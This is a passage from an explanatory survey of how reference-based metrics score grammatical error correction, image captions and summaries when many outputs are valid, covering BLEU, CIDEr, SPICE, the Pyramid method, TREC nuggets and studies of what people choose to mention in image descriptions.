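If a program estimates an 80% chance that there is an error and a 60% chance that its correction fixes it, and coverage is 0.3, correcting earns credit with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while doing nothing earns it with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The writer would prefer the correction because it probably removes an error, but doing nothing has the higher expected score as long as coverage is below one third.

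Measures that stress precision reward caution even more. Suppose an accepted correction adds 1 point and a rejected one subtracts 0.5. With a coverage of 0.5, the expected reward for correcting is then 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, which is still worse than the 0.2 for doing nothing.

The incentive should be strongest for errors with many possible repairs. Choshen and Abend compared how often the programs and the people who wrote the references changed each type of error. For singular and plural nouns, the programs made 96% as many changes as people did. The figure was 67% for determiners such as "a" and "the", 33% for prepositions, and 15% for the choice of verb. Punctuation didn't fit the pattern, since its errors have few possible repairs but the figure was only 20%.

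This comparison can't establish the cause, because choosing a better verb is also harder than adding an "s". In a second experiment, Choshen and Abend took the 100 best candidates that a program had generated for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the available references. With more references, the selected candidates changed more words. In a similar test with a simplification program, the selected candidates left 50 sentences unchanged when there was one reference and 29 when there were eight. The pool of candidates stayed the same within each test, so the difference came from the references. But because both tests selected among finished outputs, they don't show how much a program would change if developers trained it with more references.

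The usual check on a metric, whether it ranks programs in the same order as human judges do, would miss this bias. If all the programs correct too little, the metric's ranking can match the judges' even though the metric favours correcting too little.

A captioning program can also avoid risk by leaving out a colour that it might get wrong or that the references might not mention. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) analyses results from a 2015 captioning competition. Across 15 programs and a set of human captions, BLEU scores had a correlation of −0.63 with human ratings of detail, so more detailed sets of captions tended to score lower. The human captions may account for a good part of this correlation, but that would be a problem too, since a metric shouldn't penalise people for describing more.

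### Dividing by the human score

If even people can't get full marks, we could lower the standard to what people achieve. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten annotators correct the same 50 student essays. For one sentence, they produced ten different corrections. It began "To put it in the nutshell", which most of them changed to "in a nutshell", while one preferred "In summary" and one left it unchanged.

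Bryant and Ng scored each annotator against the others, then divided a program's score by the average human score. The best program from a 2014 competition came out as follows, with F₀.₅ on a scale of 0 to 100:

| References | Average human score | Program's score | Program as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.91 | 28.22 | 61% |
| 2 | 56.68 | 37.77 | 67% |
| 5 | 67.33 | 48.17 | 72% |
| 9 | 72.58 | 53.47 | 74% |

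Rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because missing references don't shrink every score by the same factor. The program's share of the human score rises by 12 percentage points with no change to the program. The shrinkage also depends on which errors a corrector attempts. When Bryant and Ng scored one error type at a time, the annotators reached almost 90 for noun number and subject–verb agreement, but much less for word choice and word order. A program that fixes only plurals and verb endings will therefore lose few points to missing references, and dividing by an average human score gives it an unfair advantage over one that attempts everything.

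The human score also reflects carelessness. The most active annotator made 5,560 edits and the least active 2,391. Bryant and Ng acknowledge that the annotator who left "in the nutshell" unchanged may have overlooked it. An oversight lowers the human average just as an unusual but valid correction does, so dividing a system's score by that average compensates for both.

Scores also depend on who writes the reference corrections. Bryant and Ng's annotators, many of whom had a background in teaching, proofreading or linguistics, averaged 56.68 with two references. The perfect corrector in Choshen and Abend's simulation scored the equivalent of 42, because it drew on corrections that online workers made to short sentences. The claim that some programs outscore people is therefore less well supported than the claim that programs change too little.

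### Collecting more captions

Nobody could collect the hundreds of references that exact matching would need, but metrics that give credit for shared words and phrases need fewer. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, tested how many are needed by scoring an extra human caption of each photograph as if a program had written it. The BLEU score for sequences of up to four words was 0.217 against five human references and 0.471 against 40. The Meteor score rose from 0.252 to 0.335. The captions were equally good in both cases, so the entire increase in BLEU comes from the references.

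Partial matching recovers faster than exact matching as references are added, because whole captions hardly ever recur but their words do. Chen and colleagues model the probability p that a person uses a particular word when the thing it describes is in the picture. Almost everyone who sees an elephant writes "elephant", but few people write "bright". If p is 0.1, the probability that all five references lack the word is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so a correct caption that uses it will probably get no credit for it. With 40 references, the probability falls to 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.015.

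Collecting many references per photograph takes considerable work. Chen and colleagues gathered 40 references for only 5,000 of their test photographs, which required about 200,000 captions, more than they collected for the other 35,775 test photographs combined.

### Scoring by consensus

More references help only if the metric uses them well. In the red-shirt example, a second reference only raised the false sentence's BLEU score. On a larger scale, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2015) found in *CIDEr* that as they added references, the single-word version of BLEU agreed less with human judgements, while other metrics agreed more.

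Their own metric, CIDEr, measures how close a caption is to what most people write. It works in three steps:

1. Break every caption into sequences of one to four words, after reducing words to their stems.
2. Weight each sequence by how often it occurs in the caption and how rare it is across the collection. The rarity factor is the logarithm of the number of images divided by the number whose references contain the sequence. In a collection of 1,000 images, a word that occurs for all of them gets log(1) = 0, and one that occurs for ten gets log(100) ≈ 4.6.
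3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the new caption and those of each reference, then average over the references and over the four lengths.

Averaging is the main departure from metrics such as Meteor, which keep only the best match. A caption can't get a high score by resembling one odd reference. Nor does the score climb just because there are more references to try: in the test by Chen and colleagues, a later version called CIDEr-D gave the human captions 0.854 with five references and 0.910 with 40. (These aren't fractions of a perfect score, because CIDEr-D uses a different scale.)

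To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs. They showed people one of these captions as a reference, along with two candidates, and asked which candidate was more similar to it. The candidate chosen for most of the references counted as the better one. CIDEr scored that candidate higher 84% of the time with 48 references, whereas the single-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE, with the customary five references, did so 76% and 74% of the time. In a pilot study, accuracy rose sharply over the first ten references and levelled off at around 50.

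Changing the formula brings smaller gains than adding references. *CIDEr-R (2021)* reports 1.2% higher accuracy than CIDEr-D when only one reference is available. In the pilot study, going from one reference to five raised the accuracy of single-word ROUGE from 63% to 77%.

The 84% also combines very different results for easy and hard cases. When one of the candidates described a different photograph, CIDEr was right 99.7% of the time. When both were human captions of the right photograph, so that several texts were valid, it was right 71.8% of the time. Even the human judgments in these cases don't establish which caption was better, because Vedantam and colleagues asked which was more typical, and they point out that people often don't prefer the most typical one. If eight people in ten mention the woman's black shirt and two mention her red skirt, the red-skirt caption will tend to score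 lower, although it is just as true. Consensus scoring therefore estimates how popular a description is among the valid ones. Some methods for evaluating summaries apply the same principle to separate facts, weighting each by how many people mention it.

CIDEr still compares words, which can differ even when captions mean almost the same thing. Anderson and colleagues give the example of "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", two captions of one picture that have no word in common. They measured how well each metric's scores correlated with the share of a program's captions that people rated at least as good as a human caption. The correlation was 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.88 for their own metric, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that captions mention. These correlations are imprecise because they are based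 on only 16 sets of captions, but the gap is large.

### References written by models

Language models can write references far more cheaply than people can. Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) used model-written references in *Khmer PFGen-Bench* to evaluate answers in Khmer, the official language of Cambodia, because they didn't trust model judges in a language with so little training data. Their test has 50 questions, such as how heat differs from temperature, and 18,274 reference answers from nine model families, each made up of one developer's models and any that others have adapted from them.

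Loem and colleagues found that mixing families made the references more varied. With 40 references per question, coverage rose from 59% when one family wrote them all to 74% when eight families contributed. With 20 references, going from four families to eight brought no further gain.

Coverage here measures shared fragments rather than whole valid texts. Loem and colleagues cut a separate answer into overlapping sequences of three Khmer character clusters and counted how many of these occurred anywhere in the references. Most of an answer's fragments can occur there even if the answer doesn't resemble any one reference. The separate answers in this comparison also came from models, so the rise to 74% shows that references from several model families contain more of another model's phrasing than references from one family do. In a further test against answers by a native speaker, coverage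 rose from 64–76% with one family to 87–89% with four. But the researchers had chosen the families to maximise this figure, and the sets of questions differed.

Varied references are useful only if they are correct. One author checked samples of the answers that survived automatic filtering. Among the Khmer references, 52% of those from Gemma-4-31B were valid, but only 8% of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B were. Getting 40 valid references per question from Qwen3-30B-A3B would take about 2,000 attempts. The final test uses stronger models for many of its references, but nobody checked those individually.

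Validity also trades off against variety. After initial training, developers train most models further to follow instructions. In Japanese, this further training raised the share of Gemma's references that were valid from 65% to 75%, but cut their coverage from 76% to 48%.

Machine-written references also inflate the scores of the models that wrote them. Including a model's own answers among the references raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight places in a ranking of 19 models. Loem and colleagues therefore leave out a model's own references when they score it. Related models still benefit from each other's references. When the researchers replaced one family's references with another's, the scores of the models that wrote the original references fell by 0.03 to 0.05.

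The resulting scores separate strong models from weak ones, but do little to separate good answers from each other. A native speaker ranked answers from four leading models and two small ones. The scores agreed with 97.4% of the comparisons between a leading and a small model, but with only 59.8% of those between two leading models, where guessing would give 50%. The native speaker was the only rater and had also written the questions and reference answers. Loem and colleagues didn't test whether wider coverage improves the agreement.

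How well models could stand in for human writers depends on how much of the range of human responses they produce. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measures this for three open tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated nouns and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. It converts each response into a list of numbers and counts two responses as similar if their lists are within a set distance of each other. A human response is covered if at least one model response is similar to it. In the paper's rope example, four people suggest "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing covers the first three.

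As a standard of comparison, Yang and colleagues measured how much of one group's responses a second, equally large group of people covered.

| Task | Covered by models, on average | Covered by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35% | 89% |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 39% | 89% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 47% | 89% |

Between 94% and 98% of the models' responses were close to something a person had written, but they clustered around the most typical human responses and missed more of the unusual ones. In the fan fiction, the models more often produced something similar to human passages with familiar characters, Hogwarts and plenty of dialogue than to those with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the series. A reference set drawn from such models would leave out many of the rarer valid texts, which small human reference sets already miss.

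Adding more models helped less and less, and the combined responses still covered less than a single group of people did. More random sampling raised average coverage for the rope from 21% to 50%, but more of the responses fell outside the human range.

The exact percentages depend on the chosen distance. For the rope, the models reached 21% of the human standard under a stricter distance and 60% under a looser one, but they stayed below the standard throughout. Yang and colleagues tested only five fairly small models with openly available weights, none of them recent. The fan fiction comparison was also between complete stories by models and excerpts that people had written for other fans. Stronger models may score higher, particularly in tasks such as captioning, where the input restricts what a writer can say.

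## Why do people mention different things in a short description?

Many valid descriptions missing from a set of references differ from those references in the facts they report as well as in their wording. A short description leaves out nearly everything in the picture. Spain and Perona, in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, observe that everyday images contain dozens of objects and that people prioritize some over others when describing them. If a picture shows 24 objects and a sentence has room for three, the writer can choose among 24 × 23 × 22 ÷ 6 = 2,024 sets, before considering colours or actions.

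We can treat content selection as a decision under a length limit. Suppose that fact *i* takes cᵢ words to state and is worth uᵢ to the reader, and that the writer has L words. The writer then looks for the facts that

maximise the sum of uᵢ, while the sum of cᵢ is at most L

Nobody calculates this when writing a caption, and the values don't simply add up. Once readers know that a woman is wearing a wedding dress, for example, they gain little from hearing that it's white. But the formula helps explain how two careful writers can make different choices. They may have different limits, or different readers in mind and so value the same fact differently. One may also have missed something the other noticed.

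### Enough and no more

The philosopher Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) gives the classical account of how much to say. Grice assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and he set out what this requires in several maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. Both depend on a purpose, so a writer asked to describe a photograph for no stated reason can't tell how much is enough.

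The maxims also explain how an accurate description can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker follows the maxims, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. Microsoft Research's *Alt text that informs* gives an example from Facebook, which used to label pictures automatically with lists such as "This image may contain: a person, shoes, a tree". A participant in a study of image descriptions joked about whether the person was wearing only shoes. A human writer who mentioned the shoes would normally mention the other clothes too, or none at all, but the program just listed what it had recognised.

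How much detail a description needs also depends on what the reader might confuse its subject with. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, gives its items short descriptions to distinguish them from others with similar names. In an example from *WikiDes* (Ta, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), Wikidata's description of the House of FitzJames was "family", while the paper's program produced "noble house founded by James FitzJames, 1st Duke of Berwick". One word is enough to tell a reader that this house isn't a building, but someone comparing several noble families needs the longer version. Similarly, if two more women in black shirts stood beside the woman in the red skirt, a description would have to mention the skirt to identify her.

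### What blind and low-vision readers need

People who are blind or have low vision often use a *screen reader*, a program that turns the contents of a page into speech or Braille. It can convey a picture only if someone has supplied a description, so a poor choice of facts affects these readers directly. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 such readers about pictures on seven kinds of source, including news sites, shops and dating sites. The information they wanted varied with the source and the surrounding content. One participant who came across a useless description on a news page expected the article to explain the picture anyway, so the surrounding text can make some facts unnecessary. The interviews were meant to find the range of preferences, and they don't show how common each one is.

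What readers want described also depends partly on their goal, and the same page can serve different goals, such as reading for pleasure or looking for a gift. In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 people about combinations of source and goal. According to the summary by Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, readers wanted to know people's identities and facial expressions and the type of place in every scenario, but wanted details such as hair colour only in some.

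Kreiss and colleagues paired each of 18 images with three Wikipedia articles and asked sighted people to describe the images as they appeared in those articles. One photograph shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A description of the gazebo's six sides and domed roof suits the article on gazebos but is of little use in the article on sculpture.

Sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four ratings for each. After reading the article, they rated the description's overall quality, how well they could imagine the picture, and whether the details were relevant. In a regression that predicted overall quality from the other ratings, the coefficients for relevance (0.44) and imaginability (0.42) were about equal. However, the same people gave all the ratings, so someone who liked a description may have rated it higher on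 everything. Raters also saw each description only with the article it was written for. Showing the same description with different articles would have been a more direct test.

These findings are a problem for reference-free metrics that compare only the image and the description, because such a metric must give the gazebo description the same score in both articles. Kreiss and colleagues tested one of them, CLIPScore. Its average score fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when they shuffled the descriptions among the images, so it can detect a description of a different image, but not one that covers a part of the image that doesn't matter to the article. A version that also took the article into account agreed better with the human ratings.

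Blind and low-vision raters tended to prefer longer descriptions, while sighted raters did not. Many guidelines recommend short ones, so sighted writers may be setting the limit too low. Writers could also let readers choose how much they want. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people received short descriptions that they could expand into longer ones, though somebody still has to decide what the short version includes.

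### One photograph for three uses

Suppose the woman in the black shirt and red skirt has just won an election, and a newspaper and the shop that sells the skirt both use the photograph. The newspaper provides a caption for people who can see the picture and a description for screen reader users, who will also hear the caption.

| Use | Sentence | What the other readers would lack |
|---|---|---|
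| News caption | Ana Ruiz at city hall on Tuesday after winning the election for mayor. | The shopper learns nothing about the skirt. The blind reader learns the occasion but not what the picture shows. |
| Shop | Red pleated skirt in cotton, knee length, with side pockets. | The sighted news reader doesn't learn who the woman is or why she is in the news. The blind reader doesn't even learn that there is a woman. |
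| Description for a blind news reader | A smiling woman in a black shirt and red skirt stands before a stone building. | The sighted news reader can already see all this. The shopper doesn't learn the skirt's length, fabric or pockets. |

All three sentences are accurate, but the news caption shares no words with the other two. A metric that counted shared words would give it zero if one of the others were the only reference. It would also be hard for a metric to check the caption against the photograph, because the picture may not reveal the woman's name or the day of the week. The picture may not show that the skirt is cotton, either.

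The differences come more from how a description is used than from the kind of person reading it, since blind people also shop and sighted people also read descriptions. The shop's sentence would work well for a blind reader shopping for the skirt. If the newspaper left out its caption, the description for screen readers would need to include the woman's name.

Someone could join the three sentences into a 38-word text without saying anything false. A writer has to choose between them only because space and the reader's attention are limited.

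### Pictures that people describe alike

Even when people have no stated purpose, several factors influence what they mention. *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg et al., 2012) groups these factors into three types: composition, such as an object's size and position; meaning, such as the category of an object or scene; and context, or how likely an object is in a given scene or an attribute is for a given object. People also tend to mention what a pictured person is interacting with. According to *Subjects and Their Objects* (2016), human descriptions in the COCO collection include 80% of these things.

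Both works measure importance by what people mention. This is convenient for predicting what they'll mention next, but it can't show that what people mention is what a reader needs.

Some pictures leave people less choice about what to mention. Jas and Parikh (2015), in *Image Specificity*, collected five descriptions of each of 888 images. Three people rated how similar each pair of descriptions of an image was, without seeing the image or knowing that both described the same one. An image's *specificity* is the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

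An image of a snowy mountain had a specificity score of 0.89, because all five people wrote about a mountain with snow on it. An image of a house scored 0.37. One person mentioned its porch, another the railing around the porch and another the very green grass. An airport interior had the lowest score, 0.11. One person mentioned its sloped roof, and another described it as "A large bowling rink". Low specificity can therefore result from mistakes as well as from different valid choices.

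Images with people in them tended to have high specificity, while images of generic buildings and blue skies tended to have low specificity. Images with larger objects had slightly more similar descriptions (the correlation with median object size was 0.16). The average length of the descriptions made no difference.

The result also depends on who writes the descriptions. When Jas and Parikh collected five new descriptions for 222 of the images, the new specificity scores correlated at only 0.54 with the old ones. Scores from different raters of the same descriptions correlated more strongly, at 0.76. Five people are evidently too few to measure reliably how much descriptions of an image vary.

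### Speakers and languages

People also look in different places when a picture has several centres of interest. In *Describing Images Fast and Slow*, Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández (2024) analysed recordings of 45 Dutch speakers who described a total of 307 photographs aloud while a device tracked their eyes. Each photograph had about 15 descriptions. Takmaz and colleagues used the first noun as a simple measure of where a description starts. Each photograph's descriptions had 6.45 different first nouns on average, ranging from one to 13.

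Across their descriptions of one busy photograph, speakers used 11 different first nouns. Some began with the pier, one with a street full of restaurants and another with the entrance to an aquarium. The count slightly overstates differences in content, because two words for the same thing count as different nouns.

Descriptions of a photograph were less similar overall when their first nouns varied more (a correlation of −0.52) and when people looked at the photograph in more varied ways (−0.49). People also took longer to start speaking about photographs whose descriptions differed more. These results fit the idea that some pictures make it harder to choose what to mention, but correlations between photographs can't show whether people mention things because they looked at them or look at things because they intend to mention them.

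The picture accounts for only part of the variation. Takmaz and colleagues tried to predict from the photograph alone how varied its descriptions would be, and their best method reached an average correlation of 0.34. They also cite an earlier analysis of the same recordings by van Miltenburg and others, who concluded that an image's contents explain the variation only to a limited extent and that Dutch and English seem to differ. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that word order and grammar may affect where speakers look and how they build a sentence.

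Descriptions also vary because of cultural knowledge. One speaker's description of the busy photograph includes "pier 39", the name of a tourist attraction in San Francisco. The name could replace a list of shops and restaurants for a reader who knows the city, but many Dutch readers would need the list.

### When a caption mentions someone who isn't there

Instructions can change what writers consider worth mentioning. People writing the COCO captions were told not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias*, used captions by 227 people who had received almost the opposite instruction. They had to give a one-sentence "best guess of what might be happening in this scene" and leave out objects that didn't help to explain it.

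The collection has 1,613 images with about ten human captions each. Many of the images are copies of a photograph from which researchers digitally removed one object or person. Madinei and colleagues gave vision-language models the same instruction and checked whether each caption mentioned a person.

On the 664 images without a visible person, 12.5% of human captions mentioned a person, compared with 48.8% of captions from 22 open-weight models. Three leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, mentioned a person in more than half of their captions. People and models hardly differed on images that did show a person. Human captions mentioned the person 93.1% of the time, and the models did so about as often or more often.

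People usually had direct evidence when they mentioned someone in a caption. Madinei and colleagues examined the most typical human caption of each image supposedly without a person and found 39 that contained a word for one. In 16 cases, a person or body part was visible, such as a hand holding a cup. In 11, the word referred to a figure in a framed photo or a similar object, or was part of a name such as "lifeguard station". In only nine did the writer infer an owner or user from traces, such as an empty chair in front of a running game. The other three were errors by the word-detection program.

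The models relied much more than the human writers on what people typically do with the objects. They mentioned a person in 73% of scenes with tools but only 23% of scenes with animals, whereas the human writers mentioned one in about 13% of scenes regardless of the objects. For example, a model would typically describe a cup on a table as someone enjoying a drink.

The instruction alone can't explain the gap between people and models, since both were given the same one. But its wording does affect how often models do this. When Madinei and colleagues told one model not to mention people or animals unless they were visible, its rate fell from 64.8% to 45.2%.

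Madinei and colleagues also asked people to choose between a human caption and a model caption of the same length. For images without a person, people chose the model's caption 34.5% of the time when neither caption mentioned anyone, and 20.2% when only the model's did. The drop occurred mainly when the model's caption stated that someone was present. When it only implied a person, for instance by calling a table ready for guests, people chose it 32.9% of the time.

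### Is the majority right about what matters?

Van Miltenburg and Elliott noticed that even the accurate captions from their program were much more general than human ones, which usually include small but salient details. They proposed that if most human descriptions mention an aspect of the image and the generated one doesn't, the generated description could be improved in that respect. For example, if seven in ten people mention a woman's black shirt, "A woman is standing in front of a building" is accurate but could be improved by mentioning the shirt. They left testing this rule to later work.

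The study of absent people is well suited to judging by majority because it has about ten captions per image and a single yes-or-no question, and everyone followed the same instruction. Madinei and colleagues compared each participant with the majority of the others. On average, a participant agreed with the majority on 89.6% of the images without people and 95.8% of those with people. The separate preference test also supported the majority's habit of not mentioning absent people. However, the rule as van Miltenburg and Elliott stated it covers only omissions, and here the models' fault was to add something that most people left out.

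Majorities are less reliable with the five captions per photograph that are common in captioning. Suppose 40% of all possible writers would mention the skirt. The chance that at least three of five writers mention it is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The skirt would therefore appear to have majority support about a third of the time. With 50 writers, the chance of this false majority falls to about 6%.

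The outcome also depends on how finely someone divides the picture into aspects. If four people in ten mention only the shirt, four mention only the skirt and two mention no clothes, eight mention clothing but neither garment has a majority. A researcher who counts "clothing" as one aspect would ask the program to mention it, while one who counts the garments separately wouldn't ask for either.

A length limit creates a further difficulty. Suppose three people each have room for two facts. One mentions the shirt and the skirt, another the shirt and the building, and the third the skirt and the building. Two of the three people mention each fact, so each description omits a fact that the majority mentions. By the rule, all three descriptions could be improved, but none of the writers has room for the missing fact. The Pyramid method for evaluating summaries avoids a sharp cut-off by giving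 a fact more weight when more people mention it.

More writers and better definitions can't correct for an instruction that rules something out. The COCO instructions also told writers not to give people proper names, so a majority of those captions will never name anyone, however many people contribute. Yet blind readers want to know people's identity in every scenario. Conversely, a majority of writers might mention an activity only because the instructions asked them to guess what was happening.

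When most writers mention an aspect, that is better evidence of its importance if they knew what the description was for. Researchers could check this by collecting captions of the same photograph under several instructions, or for several pages, as Kreiss and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. An aspect that most writers mention for every purpose probably belongs to the common core. If most mention it only for the shop's page, a program that writes for the shop should include it, but one that writes news captions can leave it out.

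## Can a scoring method accept different choices of content?

Two good summaries of a news story can report different facts, just as one good caption can mention the shirt and another the skirt. The Pyramid method uses several human summaries to assign each fact a weight. A new summary scores high if its facts are among those with the most weight, and several different selections can get the top score.

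Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) developed the pyramid method in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* because they distrusted the scores from the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly competition for summarization programs. For each clause in a single human summary, judges estimated what percentage of its meaning the summary being scored expressed. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1, while some machine summaries scored as high as 0.5. When judges repeated a comparison, they agreed with their own earlier judgment only 82% of the time.

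### Weighting facts by how many people mention them

To build a pyramid, annotators compare several summaries of the same documents and look for recurring information. Each piece of information becomes a *content unit* for scoring, a fact no longer than a clause. Its weight is the number of summaries that contain it.

One of Nenkova and Passonneau's examples uses four summaries of articles about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988. Each contains a sentence about the suspects:

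| Summary | Words about the accusation | Gives the year 1991? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "two Libyans indicted" | Yes |
| B | "Two Libyans were indicted" | Yes |
| C | "Two Libyans, accused" | No |
| D | "Two Libyan suspects were indicted" | Yes |

The annotators found two units here. The first, that two Libyans were officially accused of the bombing, appears in all four summaries, so it has a weight of 4. The second, that the indictment was in 1991, appears in three and has a weight of 3. "Accused" and "indicted" differ slightly in meaning, so the annotators had to decide from the context that both refer to the official accusation. The remaining wording in the four sentences contributed to nine other units.

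The score compares a summary with the best one that could be made from the same number of units:

D = the sum of the weights of the summary's units

Max = the highest total weight that the same number of units could have

P = D ÷ Max

A unit that isn't in the pyramid has a weight of 0 but still counts towards the number of units. To calculate Max for a summary with X units, one starts at the top of the pyramid and works down. Let Tᵢ be the number of units with weight *i*, and let *j* be the lowest weight one has to use. Then

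Max = (sum of i × Tᵢ over all i above j) + j × (X − sum of Tᵢ over all i above j)

Suppose that a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3, and that a new summary contains four units. The best choice is both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, which gives Max = 4 × 2 + 3 × (4 − 2) = 14. There are six ways to choose two units from four, so six different summaries would get full marks. A summary with weights 4, 3, 3 and 1 gets 11/14, or 0.79, because it left out a fact that every writer mentioned and included one that only one writer mentioned.

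This also solves the problem that arose when three people each had room for two facts about the photograph and chose different pairs from the shirt, the skirt and the building. Under the majority rule, all three descriptions were faulty. In a pyramid built from them, every fact has a weight of 2, so each description scores 4/4.

Nenkova and Passonneau chose the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on because they seemed the most natural, and other weights would change the scores. Squaring each weight would lower the score of the summary that got 0.79 to 35/50, or 0.70, but the same six summaries would still be the best.

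Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) point out in *The Pyramid Method* that the score resembles precision. It measures how well a summary uses its space, so a summary with just one fact of weight 4 scores 4/4. They also define a version that resembles recall, in which X is the average number of units in the human summaries. If that average is four, the one-fact summary scores 4/14, or 0.29. In the 2005 competition, which limited summaries to 250 words, this version distinguished better between programs and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

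Neither version checks whether a summary is true. If none of the human captions mentioned the woman's red skirt, "red skirt" would have a weight of 0, and so would a blue hat that isn't in the photograph. A researcher who uses a pyramid needs a separate test of accuracy.

### How many summaries a pyramid needs

Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of news articles. They scored each summary against pyramids built from one to nine of the others. When the pyramid was built from only one summary, a score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote that summary.

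They then took the nine-summary scores as correct, treated differences of less than 0.06 as meaningless, and counted how often smaller pyramids gave a different result for a pair of summaries.

| Summaries in the pyramid | Chance of reversing a real difference | Chance of any error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 35% |
| 3 | 1% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 0% | 4% |

Most of the errors with five summaries were failures to detect a difference. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that stable scores need at least five summaries. But the smaller pyramids shared summaries with the nine-summary ones, so their scores were bound to converge somewhat. Comparing them with pyramids built from nine new writers' summaries would have been a stricter test.

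Scores can be misleading when a pyramid is built from fewer summaries. One summary of articles about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a pyramid of three summaries but 0.52 against one of nine. It left out four facts that had low weights in the smaller pyramid but turned out to be common in the larger set: that the airline had asked Cathay Pacific for help, that the talks had collapsed, that the airline's refusal to cut jobs was part of the reason, and that the Philippine president had brokered a deal to end the shutdown. The summary's average score over all possible three-summary pyramids was 0.46, so the 0.76 came from a lucky choice of three. Another summary of the same articles was unlucky in the original competition, where it scored 0.10. It scored 0.63 against nine summaries, the highest of the four that Nenkova and Passonneau compared.

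Nenkova and colleagues note that Teufel and van Halteren recommended far more summaries, 20 to 30, and attribute the gap to a difference in standards. Suppose six programs score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 with one pyramid, and the same scores in reverse order with another. The two rankings are exact opposites, so they fail Teufel and van Halteren's requirement that rankings agree almost perfectly. Under the 0.06 rule, however, all six programs are equally good both times, because their scores differ by at most 0.05. Five summaries may therefore be enough to separate clearly different texts, but not to rank similar ones.

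Annotators also have to recognise the units in each new summary. In the 2005 competition, each of six pairs of volunteers did this for 27 summaries. Their agreement on which units were present was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 to 0.68, but their scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.92. This may be partly because different units can add up to the same score, since two units of weight 2 count as much as one of weight 4. The pattern was much the same for the translation editors who made similar numbers of changes to different words.

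Counting shared words is no substitute for this work, at least with good summaries. When Nenkova and Passonneau ranked human summaries by the words they shared with up to five others, the correlation with rankings from nine-summary pyramids averaged at most 0.35. Word overlap does better at comparing programs. Across 25 programs in 2005, two versions of ROUGE correlated with pyramid scores at 0.80 to 0.90.

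### Is a frequent fact an important one?

The method assumes that the more people mention a fact, the more important it is. Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires all the writers to be equally capable and good at summarizing. But it lets them rely on what people include when they write summaries instead of on judges' ratings of quality, which had proved unreliable.

Some evidence supports the assumption. In 2005, two judges rated how well each summary responded to the request it was written for. Their average ratings of the programs correlated at 0.81 and 0.90 with the recall-like pyramid score, and at 0.83 with each other. But this doesn't show that the weights helped, because a count of the units in each summary might have correlated with the ratings just as well.

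Frequency also depends on how many words a fact takes. "In 1991" adds only two words to a sentence about the Libyans, so many writers may include it even if few consider the date important. A fact that takes 20 words to explain may have a low weight because few writers have room for it, even if many consider it important.

Some units depend on others, but the method scores them as if they were independent. For example, a summary can hardly say that the indictment came in 1991 without mentioning an indictment. Nenkova and Passonneau had the impression that when two units are related, the one with the lower weight usually depends on the other. They list ignoring these links as a drawback of the method.

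Like the majority rule, the weights depend on the writers' instructions as well as the facts, so a pyramid built from descriptions written for a shop would score a news caption unfairly.

### Vital and okay nuggets

Researchers who study search engines made their lists of facts differently. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, an assessor reads the programs' answers to a question and writes a list of *nuggets*, the conference's name for content units. The assessor then labels each nugget "vital" or "okay". *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) gives the example of AARP, an American organisation for older people. That AARP has over 30 million members is a vital nugget, and that volunteers do most of its work is an okay one.

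In the early 2000s, TREC scored answers as follows:

recall = vital nuggets found ÷ vital nuggets on the list

allowance = 100 characters for each nugget found, vital or okay

precision = 1 if the answer is within the allowance, otherwise allowance ÷ length

F = 10PR ÷ (9P + R)

P and R stand for precision and recall, and this version of F gives much more weight to recall. The allowance replaces true precision, which would require assessors to count every fact in an answer. The assessors had tried this and found it impossible.

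The penalty for length is mild. Suppose an answer of 400 characters contains two of the four vital nuggets and one okay nugget. Its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 300/400 = 0.75, so F is 0.52. Tripling its length without adding a nugget lowers precision to 0.25 but F only to 0.45.

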